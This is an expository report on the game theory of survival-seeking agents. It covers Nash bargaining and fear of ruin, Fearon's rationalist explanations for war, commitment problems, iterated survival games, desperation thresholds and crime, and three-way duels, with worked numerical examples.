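In 1950 John Nash published a theory of how two players divide something valuable. If they can't agree, they get a fallback called the *disagreement point*. Nash required a solution to meet four conditions. The players should not pass up a division that both prefer, and players in identical positions should do equally well. Changing the units in which either player's utility is measured should not change the chosen division, and neither should removing an option they would not have chosen. The only rule that satisfies all four conditions sets each player's utility at the disagreement point to zero, then chooses the division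 with the highest product of the two utilities.

Suppose the prize has size 1, the first player gets x and the second gets 1 − x. They maximise u(x) × v(1 − x). At the maximum, moving a sliver of the prize from one player to the other leaves the product unchanged, which gives

u(x)/u′(x) = v(1 − x)/v′(1 − x).

The ratio u/u′ is called the *fear of ruin*. Kurz and Aumann (1977) introduced it in *Power and Taxes* while studying how a majority sets taxes when each citizen has a basic right that prevents the majority from simply taking their income. Foncel and Treich (2005) show in *Fear of Ruin* that an agent with wealth w and a small probability p of losing everything would pay about p × u(w)/u′(w) to remove the risk. The ratio is therefore the amount the agent would pay to avoid ruin, per unit of probability.

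Nash's solution makes the two players' fears of ruin equal. Suppose the first player gets a share x of the prize and has utility x, while the second gets the rest and has utility √(1 − x). Their fears of ruin are x and 2(1 − x), which are equal when x = 2/3, so the first, bolder player gets twice as much as the second, more cautious one. At an equal split, the cautious player would give up about 1% of the prize to avoid a 1% risk of breakdown, while the bolder player would give up only half as much. The bolder player can therefore press for more until both would give up the same amount to avoid that risk.

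A payoff-maximiser can also be in a weak position if a breakdown would ruin it. Suppose any agreement would keep it in the game, and its cost of ruin is K. A share x is then worth x + K more to it than a breakdown. If its rival has no such worry, Nash's solution sets x + K equal to 1 − x, so

x = (1 − K)/2.

With K = 0 it gets half the prize, with K = 0.5 a quarter, and with K at 1 or more nothing but its survival. A survival-seeker that needs a share m to survive gets exactly m, as long as m is no more than half, so it gets more when it needs more. Its rival has to give it that much to reach an agreement and gains nothing by giving more.

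### When caution helps

Economists widely accept that the more risk-averse bargainer gets less, but there are exceptions. Rausser and Simon (2015) call the relationship "highly fragile". They found that it can fail when one bargainer is more risk-averse than the other about almost all gambles, but not all. Alvin Roth and Uriel Rothblum showed in 1982 that risk aversion can be an advantage when the agreement is risky and could turn out worse than no agreement. A cautious player may then refuse to sign unless the other side compensates it for the risk. Li, Sun and colleagues, in *Risk Aversion in the Nash Bargaining Problem with Uncertainty*, identify when one side's greater risk aversion helps or hurts its opponent, and apply the results to insurance and incentive contracts.

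Caution can also help a player that expects to fight. Foncel and Treich describe a contest, based on work by Stergios Skaperdas, in which two players each have one unit of a resource and decide how much of it to turn into arms. The winner takes a prize made from what is left, and the loser gets nothing. Suppose each player's chance of winning equals its share of all the arms, and the prize is all the leftover resources. Two bold players, with utility x, each spend half their resources on arms, while two cautious players, with utility √x, each spend two-thirds. If a cautious player meets a bold one, the cautious player spends 69% and the bold one 49%, so the cautious player wins 59% of the time. Fear of ruin weakens a player in negotiations because it would lose so much if they broke down, and the same fear leads it to arm more heavily.

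### Fearon's model of war

Wars destroy lives and resources, so both sides would be better off if they agreed to the likely result without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states sometimes fight anyway. His model is now a standard starting point for studying war, and researchers have also applied it to possible conflict between people and AI systems.

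Two states, A and B, dispute a prize of size 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and the war costs them c_A and c_B. War is therefore worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. If both maximise their payoffs, they prefer any peaceful division that gives A a share between

p − c_A and p + c_B.

This interval is the *bargaining range*, and its width is the total cost of war. In Fearon's example, two players can divide $100 or pay $20 each to fight for it, with an equal chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

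A range always exists if there is a true probability that each side would win, the prize is divisible, and neither side prefers a gamble to receiving its average value for certain. Fearon thought the last assumption reasonable because leaders normally want to keep their territory and power. He compared a leader who violated it to a compulsive gambler and suggested Hitler as a possible exception. But a leader with no taste for gambling also violates it if every peaceful settlement would mean ruin.

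### Adding a survival threshold

Suppose A wins a war with probability 0.3 and war costs each side 0.1. War is then worth 0.2 to A and 0.6 to B, so two payoff-maximisers can settle on any share for A from 0.2 to 0.4.

Now suppose A is a survival-seeker that needs a share of at least m to survive. If it fights, it survives only if it wins, which happens 30% of the time. If it settles, it is certain to survive with at least m and certain to be ruined with less. So it accepts any offer of at least m and fights if B offers less. The same is true if A puts survival first and its share second. The table shows what happens if B makes a single offer that A can accept or reject.

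| A's goal | Smallest share A accepts | Shares acceptable to both | Result | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.4 | A gets 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Survival, m = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.4 | A gets 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Survival, m = 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.4 | A gets 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Survival, m = 0.5 | 0.5 | None | War | 0.6 |

With a threshold of 0.1, A is easier to exploit than a payoff-maximiser, because it accepts half as much. If the threshold is 0.5, the two cannot reach a deal, because B would rather fight than give up more than 0.4. A then fights a war that it will probably lose, because only winning can give it the 0.5 it needs. A gambler who needs 20 coins by nightfall turns to bold play for the same reason.

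A payoff-maximiser also fights in this last case, but only if K is more than 2/3. Accepting 0.4 still ruins it, so the deal is worth 0.4 − K. War gives it 0.2 on average and ruins it 70% of the time, so war is worth 0.2 − 0.7K. If K is below 2/3, it takes the 0.4 and leaves the game, like owners who sell a failing firm.

B also has to know A's threshold. Suppose B thinks A is equally likely to need 0.1 or 0.35. An offer of 0.35 avoids war and leaves B with 0.65. An offer of 0.1 leaves B with 0.9 if A accepts and 0.6 if they fight, or 0.75 on average, so B offers 0.1 and accepts a 50% risk of war. B would offer 0.35 only if it thought A was at least five times as likely to need 0.35 as 0.1. A can't solve the problem by stating its threshold, because an A that needs only 0.1 would also claim to need 0.35. According to Fearon, private information combined with an incentive to misrepresent it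 is one of the two main explanations for war between rational states.

### Lotteries and commitment

The other explanation is a *commitment problem*, in which a settlement that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them could not be trusted to keep it. The war at m = 0.5 is an example. No fixed division satisfies both sides, but a lottery can. Suppose A gets half the prize with probability q and nothing otherwise. A survives with probability q, which is better than war if q is above 0.3. B keeps 1 − 0.5q on average, which is better than war if q is below 0.8. Both sides therefore prefer the lottery to war for any q between 0.3 and 0.8.

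In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argues that war over a prize that can't be divided is itself a lottery, so both sides would prefer a lottery with the same odds and no destruction. Fearon mentions that Mafia bosses apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families. But a lottery works only if the loser accepts the result. Powell compares this to arbitration, which saves the parties the cost of a trial only if the loser can't go to court afterwards. If A loses the draw, it faces certain ruin unless it fights, and fighting still gives it a 30% chance of survival, so it would break the agreement. B knows this and has little reason to hold the draw.

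### Doubts about the settlement

A may also doubt that B will keep its word. Suppose a settlement gives A a share above its threshold, but A survives only with probability s because B may break the agreement. A survival-seeker accepts if s is at least 0.3, its chance of surviving a war, no matter how far its share exceeds the threshold.

If a payoff-maximiser gets a share x when the settlement holds and nothing when it fails, it accepts when s × x is at least 0.2. It needs s to be at least 0.8 for a share of 0.25, but only 0.5 for a share of 0.4. B can therefore overcome a payoff-maximiser's distrust by offering it a larger share, whereas a survival-seeker needs a more reliable promise. If more destructive weapons doubled the cost of war to A to 0.2, a payoff-maximiser would accept a share of 0.4 with s as low as 0.25. A survival-seeker would still need s to be at least 0.3, unless the weapons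 also changed its odds of surviving.

A settlement with a 95% chance of holding each year has only a 28% chance of lasting 25 years, which falls short of a minimum of 0.3. A survival-seeker that looks that far ahead would rather fight now, if victory would make it safe for good. If it cared only about the next ten years, it would accept the same settlement, which has a 60% chance of lasting that long.

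### The advantage of striking first

Fearon illustrated one commitment problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Cooperation in repeated games usually depends on punishing a player who cheats, but a gunslinger who has been killed can't punish the other.

States face a similar problem if attacking first greatly improves their chance of winning. Suppose A wins with probability 0.45 if it attacks first, 0.15 if B does and 0.3 if they attack together. If war costs each side 0.1 of the prize's value, a payoff-maximising A will attack unless it gets at least 0.35 of the prize, and a payoff-maximising B will attack if A gets more than 0.25. At least one side will therefore attack under any division. In general, no division keeps the peace when attacking first rather than second raises A's chance of winning by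 more than the combined cost of war.

Under the same conditions, two survival-seekers can keep the peace if some division leaves both above their thresholds. Neither gains by attacking an opponent that will leave it alone. A should attack only if it thinks the chance that B is about to attack is more than 79%. For B, which has better odds in a war, the figure is 50%. Fearon doubted that two states in this position would often go to war, because they could talk and neither would have a reason to lie. He also pointed out that weapons that make total victory and total defeat more likely could discourage war between states that care most about survival.

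### Fighting before a rival grows stronger

A state in decline may attack while it still has the advantage. Suppose the prize yields 1 unit a year and each side values each year's yield at 0.9 times the previous year's, so the whole stream is worth 10. Each side loses 1 unit by fighting, and the winner takes the whole stream. The rising state, A, would win a war with probability 0.3 this year but 0.6 from next year on.

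1. If B attacks now, it expects 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6.
2. If B waits, it can get at most 1 unit this year, the entire prize.
3. Next year A could get 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 by fighting, so it can't credibly promise to accept less. That leaves at most 5 for B, which is worth 4.5 today.
4. Waiting is therefore worth at most 5.5, and a payoff-maximising B attacks.

Both sides would prefer a settlement that gave B slightly more than 6 to war, but A would break the settlement once it grew stronger. Powell showed that the same logic explains several kinds of conflict. Bargaining fails when one side's power, measured by what it could secure through fighting, grows from one period to the next by more than peace would save. Here, what A could secure rises from 2 to 5, which is worth 4.5 today. That increase of 2.5 is more than the 2 units a war would destroy. If A's chance of winning rose only to 0.5, waiting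 could be worth as much as 6.4 to B, and peace would be possible.

A survival-seeking B instead considers whether it can keep the minimum it needs. From next year, A could get the equivalent of half the prize a year by fighting, so it would leave B up to half to avoid a war. If B can survive on that, it waits, even though a payoff-maximiser would attack. If B needs 60%, A will refuse to leave it that much. B's chance of surviving a war is 70% now but only 40% next year, so it attacks at once.

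Fearon found some of this reasoning in the origins of the First World War. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and Russia could not have committed itself to restraint in the Balkans once it was stronger. He concluded that this fear made Germany more willing to risk war but probably did not cause the war by itself.

### Giving ground piece by piece

Territory can be a source of military strength as well as the object of a dispute, so conceding it can weaken a state in later negotiations. In 1939 the Soviet Union asked Finland for some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin apparently considered necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they feared he might use the islands to demand more, and the Winter War followed. Fearon suggested that Stalin's inability to credibly promise not to do this may have contributed to a war that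 both sides wanted to avoid.

Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, modelled this problem and reached a surprising conclusion. If each small transfer of territory changes the odds of war only slightly, the two sides never fight. In the simplest version, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, and one side makes all the demands. Each year it takes a slice just small enough that the other would rather give it up than fight. The size of the slice is

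c(1 − δ)²,

where c is the other side's cost of war and δ is the weight that each year gets relative to the one before. With c = 1 and δ = 0.9, the slice is 1% of the territory. A payoff-maximiser that starts with half loses everything in about 50 years without firing a shot. In Fearon's phrase, it prefers to "go out of business" quietly.

Suppose a survival-seeker needs 20% of the territory and its rival knows this. The rival can take 30% in the first year, bringing its share to 80%, because the survival-seeker prefers certain survival on what remains to an even chance in a war. The rival then stops, because keeping 80% forever is worth 8 to it, while a war for the rest would be worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 on average. The survival-seeker loses territory faster than the payoff-maximiser but keeps the 20% it needs.

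This protection is weaker if territory has a greater effect on military strength. Suppose each extra 1% of territory adds 1.6 percentage points to the rival's chance of winning, starting from even odds at an equal split. With 80% of the territory, the rival would win 98% of the time. War would then be worth 8.8 to it, so it would attack. The survival-seeker can keep the peace only if it holds at least a third. It must therefore fight rather than accept less, even though it could live on a fifth, so an outsider might conclude that it was fighting over land it did not need.

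Bargaining can also fail if a single concession causes a sudden shift in power, as when a state gives up a mountain pass or a river crossing. In Fearon's model, a shift of any size can lead to war if the states are patient enough. Powell found that this result depends on treating the damage from war as a one-time loss, which matters less the more patient a state is. If war instead destroys a fixed fraction d of all future benefits, only a shift of at least d/(1 − d) is sure to cause war. If d is 10%, that threshold is about 11 percentage points.

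Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, also favour gradual concessions, finding that a continuous stream of payments appeases an aggressor better than a lump sum, presumably because the aggressor has something to lose if it attacks. Such payments can sustain peace between risk-neutral parties even if they shift the balance of power, but a self-enforcing peace may not be possible when the parties are risk-averse.

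### Leaders who gamble for resurrection

Small states sometimes fight wars that they are almost certain to lose. Fearon's examples include Poland in 1939 and Chechnya in 1994. He suggested that such states may want a reputation for being hard to conquer, that they may hope another power will intervene, or that their leaders may face different incentives from their citizens.

George Downs and David Rocke's 1994 article examined *gambling for resurrection*, in which a leader who expects to lose office continues a failing war in the hope of a recovery. Suppose peace today would leave a country with 60% of its territory. If it fights on, it has a 20% chance of recovering everything and an 80% chance of ending up with 30%, for an average of 44%, so peace is better for the country. But a leader who would be removed after anything short of victory has no chance of staying in office by making peace,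 and a 20% chance by fighting on. A leader who could stay in office after losing 40% of the territory, but not 70%, would make peace. The decision therefore depends on how much territory the leader must keep to stay in office, which can be far more than the country needs to survive.

Hein Goemans developed this argument in *War and Punishment* (2000). He divided governments into democracies, dictatorships and a mixed group that excludes much of the population from power but can't fully repress it. He argued that democratic leaders may lose office after a defeat but rarely suffer anything worse, and that dictators can often suppress opposition after a moderate defeat. Leaders of mixed regimes risk exile, prison or death whether a defeat is moderate or disastrous, so they have little reason to settle for a moderate one. Goemans supported this with records of leaders' fates after wars and a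 study of the First World War. He argued that Germany's leaders, who feared upheaval at home if they made peace without gains, expanded their war aims as their prospects worsened.

Other scholars have questioned how much regime type explains. Sarah Croco argued in 2011 that responsibility matters more, because the public punishes leaders who took the country into a war and is more forgiving of successors who inherited it. In *How Wars End* (2009), Dan Reiter put more weight on the fear that an enemy would break a settlement than on leaders' fear of losing office. These explanations are hard to separate, since a government that distrusts its enemy and a leader who fears removal may both reject the same peace offer. Relatively few leaders have lost major wars, so dividing them by regime type and size of defeat leaves small groups to compare.

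Powell showed that a leader can act this way without valuing office for its own sake. Suppose a state has a 30% chance of winning a war that would destroy 10% of the prize. The state as a whole would do better to accept any share above 27% than to fight, and its enemy would offer up to 37%. But suppose the state's ruling faction gets everything the state holds while in power and nothing afterwards, so that staying in office is instrumental survival. The faction is sure to keep power if it wins a war, but has only a 50% chance of keeping it if it makes peace. Peace is then worth only half the state's share to the faction, so it demands at least 54%, and war follows. The faction's rivals at home would gain from paying it to make peace, but they could not be trusted to pay once they held power.

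### When pressure stops deterring

More pressure makes a survival-seeker more likely to comply, as states that threaten a rival usually assume, but only as long as complying keeps it alive. Suppose A needs a share of 0.3 and must choose between keeping the peace and attacking B, with war costs of 0.1 as before. B can reduce A's share through sanctions or reduce A's chance of winning a war by building up its own forces.

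| A's share in peace | A's chance of winning a war | Payoff-maximiser | Survival-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 90% | Attacks | Keeps the peace |
| 0.40 | 30% | Keeps the peace | Keeps the peace |
| 0.25 | 30% | Keeps the peace | Attacks |
| 0.25 | 5% | Keeps the peace | Attacks |
| 0.15 | 30% | Attacks | Attacks |
| 0.15 | 5% | Keeps the peace | Attacks |

The payoff-maximiser here loses nothing from ruin beyond what it loses in the war. B can always deter it by making war less attractive than peace. Above its threshold, the survival-seeker is easier still to deter, and it keeps the peace even with a 90% chance of winning. Below the threshold, military strength no longer deters it, because a 5% chance of surviving through war is better than no chance in peace. B can restore deterrence only by easing the pressure until A can survive in peace.

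Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 is often cited as an example. An American oil embargo threatened to immobilise Japan's navy within a few years, and Japan's leaders chose war against a much stronger country. They could have withdrawn from China instead, so the embargo threatened their ambitions and their hold on power more clearly than it threatened Japan's existence.

A state that doesn't know its rival's threshold may wrongly conclude from early concessions that a further cut is safe. If B cuts A's share from 0.40 to 0.35 and then to 0.31, A complies each time, but the next small cut makes A attack. A payoff-maximiser can also have a threshold, at a share of 0.2 in this example. B can lower that threshold by arming, but not a survival-seeker's.

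The cost of deterrence can also put pressure on the side making the threats. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. Powell uses the letter to illustrate another cause of war, in which a state may attack because removing a threat would cost less than guarding against it forever. A payoff-maximiser compares those costs directly, whereas a survival-seeker would keep paying for its defences until the expense threatened to push it below its threshold or relying on them became riskier than war.

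## When survival depends on partners and third parties

A state is usually safer after it ruins its rival, but an agent that needs a partner's help to survive loses when that partner dies, even if it cares only about itself. In 1902 the Russian naturalist Peter Kropotkin argued that mutual aid was a major force in evolution. He had seen animals in northern Eurasia survive harsh winters and migrations together when a lone animal would have had little chance. *A two-player iterated survival game* (Wakeley and Nowak, 2019) turned this idea into a mathematical model in which, as in Slobodkin's existential game, the only payoff is to stay alive.

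### The iterated survival game

Two players face the same danger for n rounds. Each is either a cooperator or a defector throughout, whatever the other does. A player's chance of surviving a round depends on both players' types, but given those types, whether one survives the round doesn't affect whether the other does. If one dies, the other faces the remaining rounds alone.

| Situation | Chance of surviving one round | Example |
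|---|---|---|
| Cooperator with a cooperator | a | 0.8 |
| Cooperator with a defector | b | 0.6 |
| Defector with a cooperator | c | 0.9 |
| Defector with a defector | d | 0.7 |
| Cooperator alone | a₀ | 0.3 |
| Defector alone | d₀ | 0.3 |

If the example lasts only one round, it is a *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but two cooperators do better than two defectors.

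A cooperator with a cooperative partner can survive n rounds in two ways. Both players may survive every round, which has probability a^(2n). Or the partner may die in some round i, leaving the player to survive the other n − i rounds alone. Adding up these possibilities gives

a(n) = a^(2n) + Σ a^(2(i−1)) × a(1 − a) × a₀^(n−i), with i running from 1 to n.

The sum is a geometric series. The same reasoning applies to the other three pairings, so the chances of surviving all n rounds are

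a(n) = [(a − a₀)·a^(2n) − a(1 − a)·a₀^n] / (a² − a₀)

b(n) = [(b − a₀)·(bc)^n − b(1 − c)·a₀^n] / (bc − a₀)

c(n) = [(c − d₀)·(bc)^n − c(1 − b)·d₀^n] / (bc − d₀)

d(n) = [(d − d₀)·d^(2n) − d(1 − d)·d₀^n] / (d² − d₀).

In the example, these formulas give the following results.

| Rounds | Cooperator with a cooperator | Defector with a cooperator | Cooperator with a defector | Defector with a defector |
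|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| 2 | 56.0% | 59.4% | 34.2% | 40.6% |
| 3 | 37.3% | 35.3% | 19.0% | 21.8% |
| 4 | 24.3% | 20.0% | 10.4% | 11.2% |
| 6 | 10.1% | 6.1% | 3.1% | 2.8% |

A defector gains an advantage in the first round by putting its partner at greater risk. With a cooperative partner, the defector has a 90% chance of surviving that round, but the partner has a 40% chance of dying, and a player left alone survives each later round only 30% of the time. By the third round, the risk of having lost the partner outweighs the defector's early advantage. In a game of five or more rounds, cooperating gives the better chance of survival whatever the partner does, although with a defector the difference at five rounds is tiny. A survival-seeker that had to choose its type in advance would therefore cooperate, even with no concern for its partner and no threat of punishment.

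At three or four rounds the game is a *Stag Hunt*, in which cooperating is better only if the partner also cooperates. In a large population that pairs off at random, cooperators become more common if their share x satisfies

x·[a(n) − c(n)] + (1 − x)·[b(n) − d(n)] > 0.

This requires a share above 59% at three rounds and above 16% at four. From five rounds on, cooperators spread from any starting share.

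### When longer danger favours cooperation

For large n, the chance of surviving to the end depends mostly on which situation lasts longest. A situation's chance of lasting another round is a² for two cooperators, bc for a mixed pair, d² for two defectors, and a₀ or d₀ for a player alone. Wakeley and Nowak proved that if a² is the largest of these five numbers, cooperation is eventually favoured in a large population, even if a single round is a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the example, a² is 0.64, bc is 0.54, d² is 0.49 and both lone survival chances are 0.3.

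If bc is the second-largest number, as it is here, cooperating becomes the better choice against both cooperators and defectors. If d² is second-largest, a cooperator still does worse than a defector when its partner defects. But that disadvantage shrinks much faster than the advantage of pairing with another cooperator, so cooperators need only a very small share of the population to spread.

Many Prisoner's Dilemmas meet part of this condition automatically. The standard definition requires two cooperators to do better than players who take turns exploiting each other, so a is greater than (b + c)/2. It follows that

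a² > [(b + c)/2]² = bc + [(b − c)/2]² ≥ bc.

Two cooperators therefore last longer than a mixed pair. They must also last longer than a single player, which is harder because the chance that two players both survive is a².

The advantage of cooperating can take a long time to appear. In another of Wakeley and Nowak's examples, cooperators survive less often than defectors in every situation, including alone, but two cooperators together last longest. Cooperation becomes the better choice against both types only after 32 rounds. Few players live long enough to benefit, because by then even a cooperator with a cooperative partner has only about a 3% chance of being alive.

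Population size also matters. In a population of only one cooperator and one defector who survive equally well alone, the defector is more likely to survive, however long the game lasts. Helping a partner improves the cooperator's chances relative to players in other pairs, but it can't put the cooperator ahead of that partner.

### When a partner is a burden

Cooperation can also become the worse choice when danger lasts longer. Suppose a player has a 90% chance of surviving each round alone. With a partner that cooperates, its chance is 80% if it cooperates and 70% if it defects. With a partner that defects, those chances fall to 50% and 40%. In a single round, cooperating is better whatever the partner does. Over ten rounds, defecting is better in both cases. With a cooperative partner, the player survives 22.2% of the time by defecting and 21.9% by cooperating. With a defector, it survives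 11.3% of the time by defecting and 9.5% by cooperating.

This happens because an agent is now safest alone. Defecting makes the partner die sooner, which leaves the defector better off for the rest of the game. How a survival-seeker treats its partner therefore depends on whether it would be safer with the partner or alone.

If a mixed pair lasts longest, both types persist in the population, since each does better with a partner of the other type. If one type survives best alone, and better than any pair, that type takes over in a long game.

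Earlier models reached related results with different assumptions. In 1988, Ilan Eshel and Daphna Weinshall introduced a game whose payoffs were survival probabilities that changed at random from one round to the next. Their players knew the rules and the range of possible payoffs, so they could choose the best action for the situation instead of having a fixed type. As in the later game, a player might have to keep playing after its partner died.

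In József Garay's 2009 model, pairs of animals could help defend each other against a predator. In some cases, helping could not spread in a selfish population if the predator attacked once, but could if it attacked eight times. In one of Kris De Jaegher and Britta Hoyer's 2016 models, the attacks threatened a shared resource instead of the players' lives. More attacks could again turn a situation that discouraged cooperation into one that favoured it, but they had different effects under other parameter values. Greater danger favours cooperation when cooperation preserves something the players will need later, but not in general.

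### Thieves with little to lose

Partners may also differ in how close they are to disaster. De Courson and Nettle (2021), in *Why do inequality and deprivation produce high crime and low trust?*, modelled a population in which each agent's behaviour depends on its resources. They assumed that falling below a certain level of resources, the *desperation threshold*, is extremely damaging.

In each period, an agent chooses one of three actions:

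- Working alone costs 1 unit and returns 1, so it leaves the agent's resources unchanged.
- Cooperating in a group of five costs 1 unit and returns 1.2, unless someone in the group steals the proceeds, in which case it returns nothing.
- Exploiting a cooperative group gains 5 units with probability 2/3 and loses 10 with probability 1/3, when the thief is caught and punished. The average gain is zero.

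The threshold is at zero resources. An agent below it loses 5 units of fitness each period but stays in the game and may recover. In this report's terms, falling below the threshold is not ruin, and the agents are payoff-maximisers facing a finite penalty. Random changes also gradually pull each agent's resources towards the population average.

De Courson and Nettle computed the best action by working backwards from a final period.

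| Agent's resources | Best action | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Desperately low | Exploit | Only a large gain can lift the agent above the threshold at once |
| Slightly higher, but still short of the threshold | Cooperate, even if trust is low | One successful round of cooperation is enough |
| Just above the threshold | Work alone, even if trust is high | A single theft would push the agent below |
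| Comfortably above the threshold | Cooperate if trust is high, otherwise work alone | Cooperation pays if theft is rare enough |

For a comfortable agent, the average return from cooperating is 1.2 times the probability that nobody steals. This exceeds the 1 unit from working alone only if that probability is above 1/1.2, or about 83%.

The model resembles the one in which a gambler needs 20 coins by nightfall and turns to bold play, but here desperate agents gamble by stealing from others. If enough agents are desperate, everyone else stops cooperating. In one simulation, 500 agents started with an average of 5.5 units and a standard deviation of 4. Trust collapsed within a few periods, the better-off agents worked alone, and the desperate ones kept trying to steal. Nobody produced a surplus, so average resources never grew. When the standard deviation was 3, cooperation spread and eventually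 lifted almost everyone above the threshold. If resources are normally distributed, about 8% of agents start below the threshold when the standard deviation is 4, and about 3% when it is 3.

### Why harsher punishment may fail

Suppose an agent has −3 units. Ignoring random changes, it will still be below the threshold next period if it works alone or cooperates. If it steals, it has a 2/3 chance of reaching 2 units. If it gets caught, it falls to −13 when the punishment is 10 units, or to −23 when it is 20. But the penalty for being below the threshold is 5 in either case, so the harsher punishment does little to change the agent's choice. In the model, a desperate agent does best by stealing even when the punishment is large enough that stealing loses units on average.

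Harsher punishment can increase theft. When a population is close to the boundary between widespread cooperation and none, a punishment of 20 or 25 units can push it towards no cooperation. An agent that steals once and gets caught ends up so far below the threshold that it has to keep stealing. Raising the probability of punishment does not have this effect, and if the probability is high enough, some agents near the threshold cooperate because stealing is unlikely to succeed. Social mobility also helps, but only when it is so high that agents expect to recover without taking a risk.

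Punishment still matters, because with almost none, everyone has a reason to steal and cooperation always collapses. If punishment is greater but still too light or too rare to make stealing unprofitable on average, people just above the threshold don't steal. The desperate still do, and so do the comfortable, because a loss wouldn't push them below the threshold.

The model leaves out reputations, friendships and lasting groups, which help real people cooperate. This may be why its populations end up with either almost no theft or no cooperation. De Courson and Nettle also acknowledged that nobody had shown desperation thresholds to be widespread. As supporting evidence, they cited the Eastern Cherokee, who paid members of the tribe an unconditional income from casino profits. Minor offending by young people in households that received the income fell markedly without any change in punishment.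 This fits the model, but extra income could reduce crime even if there were no threshold.

*Why is violence high and persistent in deprived communities?* extends the model to violence that brings no material gain. If some people are desperate enough to steal, others may use violence to signal that they are tough and so make themselves less likely targets.

### Tests of the desperation threshold

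Radkani, Holton and colleagues (2023), in *Desperation and inequality increase stealing*, tested the model in four online experiments with 1,000 adults in Britain and the United States. Players chose between working alone, cooperating and stealing, and could exchange their points for money at the end. Players with a threshold lost part of their earnings for every round below it.

In the third experiment, stealing won 10 points or lost at least 15, with equal probability. When 200 points was a desperation threshold, the odds that a player would steal were 3.3 times as high below it as above it. There was no difference when 200 points was not a threshold. The comparison is needed because players with few points might steal more for other reasons, such as having been robbed.

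The prediction about punishment had less support. Doubling the loss from 15 to 30 points roughly halved the odds of stealing among players below 200 points, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Players with a threshold showed no sign of being less sensitive to the size of the loss than players without one. The experiment did not vary the probability of punishment.

In the fourth experiment, some groups started with equal points and others with unequal points. Stealing did not clearly differ between them over the whole game, but the groups became similar after about four rounds because many of the poorer players climbed back above the threshold. In those first four rounds, unequal groups with a threshold stole more, but they did not trust or cooperate less. The researchers decided to analyze these rounds separately only after seeing the results, so this is weaker evidence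 than a planned test.

An experiment that sets a threshold can show that people respond to it, but not that they have one in daily life. De Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2025), in *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking*, looked for such everyday thresholds in repeated surveys of 472 adults in France and Britain. Respondents chose between a 50% chance of €800 and various sure amounts. If people have thresholds, those just above theirs should avoid risk and those below should seek it, so risk-taking should fall and then rise, in a V-shape, as resources increase.

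The researchers found a V-shape when they measured resources by how likely people thought they were to lose their job, lose their home or become destitute, but only about 4% of the answers lay below the turning point. They found no clear V-shape with an objective measure based on monthly income and unavoidable costs, which left out savings. With both measures, risk-taking varied more among people with fewer resources. Among the 5% who felt least secure, 12% took gambles that were worse on average than the sure amount, compared with 6% of the whole sample. However, 24% of this group refused every gamble, compared with 17% of the whole sample.

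The gambles were hypothetical, and anxiety could both make people feel poorer and change their answers, so the results suggest but don't establish that real thresholds exist. But they show why studies that look for a single effect of poverty on risk-taking may disagree. De Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2026) argue in *Explaining the paradoxical effects of poverty on risk taking* that thresholds arise because some basic needs are all-or-nothing. An extra dollar is worth much more if it completes someone's rent payment than if it still leaves them short.

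### Three-way duels

An agent can also benefit from a conflict between two others. In a puzzle that dates from the 1930s, three people take turns shooting until only one is alive. The economist Martin Shubik later called this a *truel*. Suppose A hits a target 30% of the time, B hits 50% of the time and C never misses. They shoot in that order, skipping anyone who is dead, and each may aim at either opponent or miss on purpose.

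Start with the duels that follow the first death. If A and B are left and A shoots first, A wins with probability

0.3 / (1 − 0.7 × 0.5) = 6/13, or about 46%.

If B shoots first, A must survive that shot to get a turn, so its chance of winning halves to 3/13, or about 23%. If A or B faces C and shoots first, it wins only if that shot hits.

While all three are alive, each player reasons as follows:

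1. C prefers to kill B. It then faces A, who has one shot at 30%, so C wins 70% of the time. If C killed A instead, B would get a shot at 50%.
2. B has to shoot at C, because C will otherwise kill B on the next turn.
3. If A misses on purpose, B hits C half the time, and A then has the first shot in a duel with B. The other half of the time, C kills B and A has one shot at C. A's chance of survival is 0.5 × 6/13 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.38.
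4. If A shoots at C and hits, B shoots first in the duel that follows and A survives 23% of the time. If A misses, its chance is 38%, as before. The average is 0.3 × 0.23 + 0.7 × 0.38 = 0.34.
5. If A shoots at B and hits, C kills A. If A misses, its chance is again 38%, so the average is 0.7 × 0.38 = 0.27.

A does best to miss on purpose, which gives it a 38% chance of survival, compared with 27% for B and 35% for C. Killing C would remove the most dangerous opponent but also make A the next target. If A shot at C, B would gain most, because its chance of survival would rise from 27% to 42%.

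Marc Kilgour analysed the general case in 1975. *Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel* describes his results for *stationary strategies*, in which a player's choice depends on who is alive and whose turn it is, but not on earlier shots. If the three players have different accuracies, there is essentially one equilibrium, in which the two stronger players shoot at each other and the weakest can wait. For many combinations of accuracies, the weakest player has the best chance of survival.

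The weakest shooter loses this advantage if its aim is too poor. If A hits only 10% of the time and nothing else changes, it should still miss on purpose, but it survives 14% of the time, compared with 41% for B and 45% for C. Waiting gives A the first shot in a duel, but A may shoot too badly to win it.

*Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel* adds another exception. If players can respond to earlier shots and the two stronger ones shoot before the weakest, there can be an equilibrium in which the strongest is the most likely to survive. In this equilibrium, the two stronger players don't shoot. If the weakest didn't either, the truel would end with no winner and a payoff of zero for everyone. The weakest therefore has to shoot at one of them, chosen at random. The strongest benefits whenever the weakest shoots at the middle player. The equilibrium in which the two stronger players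 shoot at each other still exists, so the rules alone don't determine which player does best.

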